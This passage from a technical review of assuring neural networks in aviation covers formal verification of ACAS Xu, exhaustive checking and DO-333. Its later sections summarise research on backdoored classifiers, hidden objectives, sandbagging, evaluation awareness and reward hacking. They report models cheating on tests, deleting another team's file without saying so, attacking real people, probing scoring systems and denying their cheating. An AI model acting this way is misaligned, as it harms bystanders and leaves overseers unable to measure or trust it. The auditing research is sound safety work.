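| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Computing time depended heavily on the size of the input region. For one encounter, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

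The two violations had different causes. For property 2, the written property was at fault. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and engineers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The counterexamples led them to re-examine the property, much as a gap in structural coverage would have done. For property 8, the network's output contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had revealed this discrepancy before the proof tool confirmed it.

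Cofer describes a more surprising result from Marabou, a later tool from the same line of research. In 2023, Cong Liu, Cofer and Denis Osipychev used it to show that the Boeing collision-avoidance network failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Marabou also confirmed, as the engineers expected, that the network always turned its own aircraft away when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. An engineer who had checked only aircraft flying in the same direction would have had a valid proof but missed the unsafe behaviour with an oncoming intruder.

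Correct advice at one moment does not guarantee a safe encounter, because the aircraft moves and the system then gives new advice. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) analyzes this repeated cycle for the five ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude, including the aircraft's motion and the logic that switches between networks. The analysis established that the aircraft stayed safe in every scenario the researchers proposed, even with some uncertainty about its starting position. This is closer to showing that an encounter is safe than checking advice at a single moment, although the result still depends on the choice of scenarios.

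### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and propagated bounds, but never split, solved 1,551.

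ACAS Xu is still among the problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on property 1. The other networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The controller remains stable |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties above |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | All points near a sentence get the same label |
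| Estimator of a component's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Robustness, monotonicity and expected output ranges |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. A proof may be feasible for a network with 138 million parameters when only one pixel can change, but infeasible for a much smaller network over a wide range of inputs. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only two or three layers. The sentence classifier is a small network that takes numbers produced by a language model as input, and the proof does not cover the language model.

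Most of the image properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the answer. These changes are often very small, such as camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre in one set of problems. A stable answer can still be wrong, and the two vision transformers correctly classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images. The competition therefore uses images that they classify correctly.

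Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of small photographs trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct answer was stable for 66 per cent. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

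The estimator of remaining life, from Collins Aerospace, is more closely connected to engineering requirements. It uses sensor readings to predict how long a mechanical component will last. Collins used it in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a 2023 project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project's report, which Cofer outlines, reviews the available methods, matches them to EASA's objectives, and demonstrates checks of stability, robustness and monotonicity.

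Monotonicity means that the output moves in a consistent direction as an input changes. For example, an engineer might require that the estimated life never increases as a sensor reading worsens. In the competition version, the monotonicity checks start from randomly chosen test points and shift inputs by 5 to 20 per cent, so they can prove monotonicity only near those points. Other properties set an expected range of outputs for a whole range of inputs, which makes them more useful as requirements.

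The tools make mistakes. α,β-CROWN had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 and a new tool, Agate, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples because showing that a proof is false requires finding an input that violates the property. Some problems therefore have answers known in advance, including a set with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches rarely find them.

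Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Engineers who use a verifier like Vibecheck would not need to trust its code if it also produced a proof that a simpler program could check. Marabou already produces such proofs for some networks. Cordeiro and colleagues report that other researchers have written a checker for Marabou's proofs in a language that lets them verify the checker too, though exact arithmetic makes it slower. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such proofs in the competition.

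### Checking every input

Engineers can test a network on every possible input if there are few enough of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems that advise on horizontal and vertical manoeuvres respectively. As with ACAS Xu, the networks compress a table that already contains the correct advice.

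A Safety Net consists of the networks and a small table of their mistakes. The team ran each network on every entry in the original table and stored the entries it got wrong. In operation, the system checks the table of mistakes first and runs the network only if the input is not there. The combined system therefore gives the right advice for every entry in the original table, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a larger table of mistakes.

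| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct advice from the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. The team trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake because it hides failures on new inputs. The network receives no new inputs here because the system first rounds every measurement to the nearest entry.

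The remaining risk comes from rounding, which happens outside the network. HCAS has 41 values for each angle over a full circle, so neighbouring values are about 9 degrees apart on average. The advice is correct for the rounded encounter but may not be the best for the real one. The original tables reduced this problem by interpolating between entries. An earlier Safety Net, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, instead divided a simplified version of the task into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools then checked whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, so the guarantee also covered the values between table entries.

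Exhaustive checking is feasible when there are few inputs, each with a limited number of values, and the correct output is available for every combination. Christensen and colleagues measured about 46 microseconds per VCAS query on an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking all 36.5 million combinations one at a time would take less than half an hour. A full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion combinations per network, which would take about 15 hours to check. Storage would be a bigger problem, because even an error rate of 0.35 per cent would leave 4.2 million mistakes to store for each network. Checking a network with ten inputs of 40 values each would take about 15,000 years.

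For small systems that meet these conditions, exhaustive checking gives better evidence about unintended behaviour than any coverage measure, because every input has a required output and engineers have compared the system's actual output with it.

### Between the proof and the deployed system

Most proofs cover much less than the full requirement. ACAS Xu's property 5 requires the system to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but Katz and colleagues checked it on only one of the 45 networks. Their proof would still hold if the other 44 advised a left turn in that situation.

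Properties are difficult to write for camera images, so researchers often use partial ones such as robustness. They can express more meaningful properties by placing an image generator in front of the network. In a VNN-COMP problem, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scene. The tool has to prove that the network's distance estimate from the resulting image stays close to the distance given to the generator. The property now concerns distance instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

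Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between meaningful quantities and a network's numbers the "embedding gap". Even a yes-or-no input can cause it. Developers may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, while the verification tool checks every value from 0 to 1 because that is faster. The tool may then report a counterexample at 0.5, which the system could never receive. The sentence classifier also has the opposite problem, because its property covers a box around known rephrasings of a sentence and a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

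A proof may also fail to hold for the network that runs, because verification tools usually treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. With exact arithmetic, the five-neuron altitude limiter never returns more than 40,000, and a tool could prove this. But most networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. At an input of 40,000 feet, the three neurons behind the hidden defect contribute roughly −274 million, +548 million and −274 million, which should cancel exactly. After rounding, they leave 32, so the program returns 40,032. On a processor that multiplies and adds in one step, with a single rounding, it returns 40,018.

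This particular error depends on the weights, but researchers have found the same problem in real verification results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that violate a supposedly proven property once the computer rounds its numbers. The order of the additions can also change the result, and the standard file format for networks does not specify that order. VNN-COMP's organisers had to allow for such differences in their rules. If a counterexample misses the forbidden output by up to 0.0001 when they run it themselves, they neither penalise it nor treat it as proof of a violation.

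Reluplex also rounded its own calculations. It measured the accumulated error and restarted from the original equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers. An engineer can address these problems by analysing the exact arithmetic of the deployed program, or by proving the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Existing tools for analysing ordinary programs scale poorly to neural network code, so using a margin is often more practical.

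### What DO-333 requires instead of structural coverage

Aviation already has rules for using proofs in place of tests. RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, in 2011. It requires developers to use a precise mathematical notation, justify every assumption, and justify the claim that the method never proves a false property. They must also show that the properties proved for the analysed program hold for the program on the aircraft, and they must still run some tests on the target computer.

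A proof does not execute the code, so structural coverage has no direct meaning for it. When proofs replace the tests that coverage would normally assess, DO-333 sets four other objectives:

- The analysis covers each requirement completely.
- The set of requirements is complete.
- The program has no unintended data flow, such as an output that depends on an input it should ignore.
- The program contains no extraneous code, including dead code, and any deactivated code is accounted for.

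Together these objectives serve the same purpose as coverage does for tests. If the requirements specify everything the program should do, and a proof shows that the program meets them all, then it can do little that the requirements don't specify.

Verification tools can help with the first objective, since a proof covers all inputs in the stated range. The objectives for data flow and extraneous code are less useful for a trained network. Every input usually connects to every output, and the pixels that show a car's colour also show its position, so an engineer cannot stop colour from influencing the result without also losing position. The program that runs the network is a short loop with no extraneous lines, whatever behaviour the network's weights produce.

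Assurance therefore depends mostly on the completeness objective. DO-333 calls for requirements that specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. The altitude limiter's requirement does this, but the ten ACAS Xu properties don't specify the advice for many encounters. The original table can fill those gaps at its grid points, so Safety Nets come close to meeting the objective.

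A network that recognises pedestrians has no such table. Its developers work from labelled pictures rather than a complete specification, so they cannot meet this objective.

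## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down, so it can't show how much unwanted behaviour engineers overlook. Researchers can measure this by having one team train a network with a known fault and asking auditors who don't know the fault to look for it. Some auditors get black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, while others get white-box access, which also lets them examine weights and activations. Since the first team knows the fault, it can score both approaches.

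Software engineers have long planted bugs in ordinary programs for the same reason. Suppose testers find 10 of 20 planted bugs and 30 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the program started with about 60 natural bugs, and about 30 remain. The assumption that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find is much harder to defend for neural networks.

### Poisoned image classifiers

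A poisoned classifier, such as the digit reader that learned to classify a small white square as a 7, gives an attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) trained six poisoned networks, four that read digits and two that recognise traffic signs. The networks were 92 to 98.7 per cent accurate on clean test images, so tests with clean images would not reveal the fault. With the trigger in place, they gave the attacker's answer at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

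The team wanted to use formal verification to prove that a network has no such fault. Robustness properties usually concern changes to one image, but a trigger has to work on many images. Given a set T of images that the network f classifies correctly, the network counts as poisoned if there is a patch p and a label t such that

f(x with patch p) = t for every x in T, with at most k exceptions

The method searches for such a patch as follows:

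1. Take an image from T, a position for a small square patch, and a label.
2. Ask a verification tool whether any pixel values in the patch would make the network give that label.
3. If so, try the same values on the other images. Report a trigger if they fail on no more than k images. Otherwise exclude those values and ask again.
4. If no values work, move on to the next label or position.
5. Declare the network free of poisoning once k + 1 images have resisted every label at every position.

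The last step is valid because a successful trigger may fail on only k images. But the search is slow. A 3-by-3 patch can go in 484 positions on a 24-by-24-pixel digit image, which makes 4,840 searches for ten labels. The team allowed half an hour for each, so a single image could take 100 days. The published algorithm also treats a search that runs out of time as if no values worked, so its verdict of "poisoning free" is a proof only if every search finished.

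The method found triggers. In the digit experiment, the team stopped searching as soon as a patch worked on one of 16 images. Four patches found this way on two small networks worked on about 95 to 97 per cent of test images for the network each came from. The patches did not need to match the original trigger's pixel values or position. They also worked on 40 to 81 per cent of images for two larger digit networks.

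All six networks were poisoned, so these results show that the method can find a trigger, but not that it can confirm a clean network has none. A proof that no trigger exists would cover only patches of the chosen size and the images in T. A proof for a small network would not automatically apply to a larger one trained on the same data.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) tries to verify that a network has no backdoor that works at a given success rate. It combines statistical sampling with abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval bounds. The guarantee does not rule out a trigger that works less often than that rate, which could be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. Goldwasser and colleagues' result on undetectable backdoors also makes it unlikely that any practical method could verify that every kind of network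 is free of backdoors.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Faults in language models can be broader than a response to a single trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models overrate such recipes. It had also learned not to reveal this objective when asked.

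Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams drew evidence from the model's behaviour, its internal activations, and searches of the training data.

This result suggests that fuller access helps, but it does not show that examining the network's internals was the reason. The teams with the weights also had the training data, which may have been more useful. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and none of them could repeat the game after learning the answer.

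Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can investigate the same model any number of times. The agent had tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining activations. It solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. If attempts were independent, at least one in a set of five would be correct about half the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise which one.

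### How interpretability differs from coverage

Interpretability is structural analysis that tries to establish what a network's internal signals mean, whereas neuron coverage records only whether a neuron was active. If an engineer could label neuron 3 of the altitude limiter "altitude above 31,216 feet", they could then ask which requirement mentions that altitude. Asking the same question about the ordinary program exposed its hidden branch.

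In a large network, one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for meaningful combinations of activations. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on activations from known examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. For activations a₁ to aₙ, a linear probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers must decide in advance what to look for and find good examples of it. A probe can therefore miss a kind of fault that nobody anticipated, much as a requirements-based test can.

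A sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples. It approximates the whole list of activations, **a**, as a sum of "features":

**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + fₘ**dₘ**

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations that the autoencoder learns from many texts, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current word. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few of these patterns, called features, describe each word. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "criticism of regulation".

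A feature's name can suggest a behaviour that nobody had thought to test, as a coverage gap can in conventional software. But the name is a guess, and an active feature does not necessarily indicate a fault. For example, a deception feature might be active because the user is writing a spy novel.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring one country's interests. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of the same language model in different ways. Each model rarely disclosed its planted behaviour when asked.

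The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the team gave it one extra tool at a time. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
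| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a second model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with varied openings from a second model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

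The three most successful tools were all black-box. Without the second model, their success rates fell to between 34.5 and 35 per cent, about the same as for chat alone. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the two groups with stronger training against confession.

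Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Their best result was on a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the black-box tools. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated other people normally. No white-box tool helped the auditor find this behaviour, but it did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool.

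One model's planted fault was to write code that passed specific test cases without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues do not conclude that the internal evidence was worthless. They call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve.

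That reply is plausible, but it applies to black-box tools too. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a second model, the auditor never used it. Petri's conversations also distracted the auditor. They lowered its successes from 60 to 37 of 64 runs on models that withheld information to protect animals, although they raised them from 17 to 41 on models that agreed with users who were wrong. Encouraging honesty did worst, partly because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

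Sheshadri and colleagues also cite more encouraging work by Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, this use of white-box access requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

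The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

### False accusations

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so its success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a test of human auditors. "Sandbagging" means that a model hides its abilities during tests, which could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

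The auditors received five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three had odd but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. With 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, vary the prompts and apply probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. They would also have got two right by flagging all five models, and three right by flagging none.

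Probes did better than black-box methods and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also responded to odd behavior in harmless models, and the auditors had trouble deciding which detections to trust. *AuditBench* and this game therefore differ on which kind of access is better. They also involve different faults. A model flatters users openly, whereas a deliberately low test score can look like a genuine lack of ability.

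Retraining was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not reliably show that a model had been sandbagging. Retraining may still be enough for a developer who needs to know what a model can do, because the retrained model's score measures this regardless of what caused the earlier score.

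After the game, the two teams tried more methods together, and sparse autoencoders and new probes showed promise. By then everyone knew the answers, and Taylor and colleagues do not treat these results as strong evidence that the auditors could have won. They also decline to estimate detection rates from one audit team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game.

### Tests that a model can recognise

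An auditor who studies behaviour also has to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the audit. The failure-rate formula depends on the same assumption, because it applies only when tests are drawn from the conditions of use. If a model can detect a test and change its behaviour, a million passed tests may show only how it behaves when tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that models have become more aware of tests as their general abilities have grown. Pre-release tests also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). However, a model could recognise every time that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

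cheema describes how Anthropic used white-box methods to look for signs that its model Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal signals connect its awareness of the test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

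*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a controlled comparison using a "honeypot", a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an extra sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the extra sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
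| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A test that was obviously a test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate almost fivefold. peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment. But the method is sound and takes little work compared with a full audit, and developers could repeat it across their own tests.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

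Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because the model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, since it may behave well only for that reason.

### Cheating on tests

A model can also exploit a weakness in a test to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. This undermines requirements-based testing because the model produces the expected result without meeting the requirement.

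Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

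| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models differ enough in how often they cheat to matter to anyone choosing one, but the percentages depend heavily on the scenarios. In peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent, but Gray Swan found the same rate for both. These percentages are not estimates of how often the models cheat in everyday work.

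AISI found cheating by all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the scoring software for answers. In one test that a configuration mistake had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

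AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. Asking the models did not reliably reveal it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that they often failed to acknowledge cheating, and that less than half said the rule-breaking was wrong when a user challenged them. A tester who sees only the score can't correct for sandbagging, which makes a model look less capable than it is, or for undetected cheating, which can make it look more capable.

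Researchers can make cheating easier to detect by planting the fault in the test instead of the model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known loopholes to a set of programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one, without a human or another model judging each run. Efroni also used the tasks to study whether prompt instructions can prevent cheating, including kinds the instructions don't cover.

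A model may not exploit a planted loophole, or honeypot, if it detects that the loophole is bait. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's honeypots, but it cheated on a programming task whose scoring flaws had not been planted. peralice concluded that the model still exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the main improvement was on recognisable honeypots.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

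The calculation with 20 planted bugs works only if planted and natural bugs are equally hard to find. If the testers found half of the planted bugs but only a quarter of the natural ones, the program would have had 120 natural bugs instead of 60. Researchers who plant faults in neural networks have reasons to expect both overestimates and underestimates.

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model extra training on one narrow behaviour, and Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a small and readable part of the network's activations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more widely. Interpretability methods could then do even worse on natural faults than they did in *AuditBench*.

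Planted faults may also be unrealistically hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trained their models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might adapt when auditors try to draw out its abilities, which the planted versions did not do.

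Nobody knows where natural faults would fall between the easiest and hardest groups in *AuditBench*. Both *AuditBench*'s main results and the final sandbagging game rely on a single underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is old and small by the standards of 2026. Developers can therefore use their success rates to compare tools on the same models, but not to estimate what share of the faults in a new model an audit would find.

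The cheating rates come closer to measuring natural faults, because nobody set out to train those models to cheat. The rates did not rise with capability, so AISI's researchers think the cause is how developers train and align their models. The cheating was also easier to detect than a hidden objective, because deleting a file or attacking the scoring software leaves a record.

An auditor can fail a planted-fault experiment despite finding a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults before adding their own, so an auditor who found an existing fault but missed the planted behaviour would have failed, even though the fault they found was a real problem.

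## Reports from aviation certification projects

Experiments with planted faults measure how well a method finds known defects, but a company that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft needs evidence about its particular system that an aviation authority will accept. Engineers on four projects have tried to assemble such evidence, or to work out how to, without useful structural coverage.

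The people who built or proposed these systems wrote most of the reports on them. These reports can show that a kind of evidence is obtainable and where the engineers lacked methods, but they can't establish a failure rate because the tests are too few or too unlike real operation.

| Project | Level | Evidence from requirements | Evidence from structure | Protection against unintended behaviour |
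|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport-sign reader | D, then C | Tests on simulated and real images | Reviews of the network's design, for C only | None needed at D; a second network and a monitor at C |
| Cruise-altitude adviser | D | Tests within the ODD | A description of the network | The pilot decides |
| Runway-alignment system | A (hypothetical) | Example requirements, errors on test images | None | Input filters, three networks and a comparison of their outputs |
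| Collision avoidance | None assigned | Simulated encounters and flights | Later analysis with Marabou | A monitor and a backup planner |

### An airport-sign reader at Level D

Pilots taxiing at a busy airport read signs to avoid entering a runway by mistake. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds these signs in camera images, draws a box around each one, and labels it as a red instruction sign or a yellow information sign. Conventional software then reads the text. In the least critical version, the system announces the sign to the pilot. Because the pilot can still see the sign, a failure would have only a minor effect, which justifies Level D.

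Under the requirements, the system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in clear weather and normal light, with a precision of at least 95 per cent. The team chose these numbers arbitrarily. Precision normally means the share of a network's detections that are correct, but the team divides correct detections by the number of real signs, which measures the share of signs the network finds. A network that found every sign but also mistook hangar doors for signs would score 100 per cent, so the measure misses an obvious kind of unintended behaviour.

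The team generated 500 labelled images with the FlightGear flight simulator and set aside 30 per cent for testing. It also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Robustness tests added dark scenes, poor visibility, and objects that carry text but are not signs. On the combined simulated and real test images, the network scored above 99 per cent.

This score is probably optimistic. When the network did badly on the test images, the team looked for the causes, corrected or added data, and retrained it until it passed, so the test images influenced the network they were used to evaluate. Even if the network had no failures on 200 new images, that would show only with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

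The robustness tests were also lenient. On images of a sign in the dark or in fog, the network passed if it detected the sign correctly or reported nothing. On images with no sign, it passed if it reported nothing. A network that never reported a sign would therefore have passed every robustness test, although it would have failed the normal tests.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) reviews the 43 verification objectives in DO-178C, only nine of which apply at Level D. At that level, developers have to show that the program meets its high-level requirements, that each of those requirements has a test, and that the program copes with abnormal inputs. They don't have to trace the detailed design to the requirements or measure structural coverage.

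The argument depends on how Dmitriev and colleagues classify the network under the standard. They treat the written requirements and the training data as high-level requirements, which reviewers can check, and the trained network as low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. The objectives that a network cannot meet concern low-level requirements or code structure, so none of them applies at Level D.

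If the weights are classified as requirements at higher levels, code that reproduces them is correct even if the weights themselves are wrong. In the five-neuron altitude limiter, the weights that produce an output of 0 at 31,217 feet would be part of the specification, so a programmer who implemented them exactly would have made no mistake.

### A second network in place of coverage

A more critical version of the sign reader would brake the aircraft if the pilot ignored a warning about a no-entry sign. That puts it at Level C, where statement coverage and traceability to low-level requirements become compulsory. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, examined 23 objectives that Level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the network model instead of the final code on its target computer. For the rest they relied on the system's architecture.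 They count five such objectives in the text, but their table marks only four:

- Identify low-level requirements that do not come from a higher requirement, and report them to the safety assessment.
- Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones.
- Show that the tests cover the low-level requirements.
- Achieve statement coverage.

In conventional software, all four help engineers find functions that are not in the requirements. The replacement is a second network that does the same job and a monitor that compares their outputs. The networks have different designs, with 19 and 50 layers in their main parts. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

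The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks give the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. It measures the overlap as

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

and requires a value of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if each covers about half of the other, since 0.5 / 1.5 is 0.33.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Safety depends instead on how often both networks make the same mistake. The paper gives no count of shared mistakes, and the test images would have been poor evidence for one because the second network got all of its own test images right.

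The two networks will probably make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's independently written programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, and three ImageNet classifiers shared over a third of the failures that Mozumder and colleagues examined. The sign reader's two sets of images also follow the same data requirements. These require images from the same three airports, taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, although the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. They don't cover night. If both networks miss a sign at 60 metres, their outputs agree and the monitor doesn't block them.

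When the networks disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid. A braking system would then not brake, so the pilot would still be the last protection. The approach also assumes that two Level D networks can together form a Level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA currently does not lower the level required of a network for being part of a larger system.

### A cruise-altitude adviser

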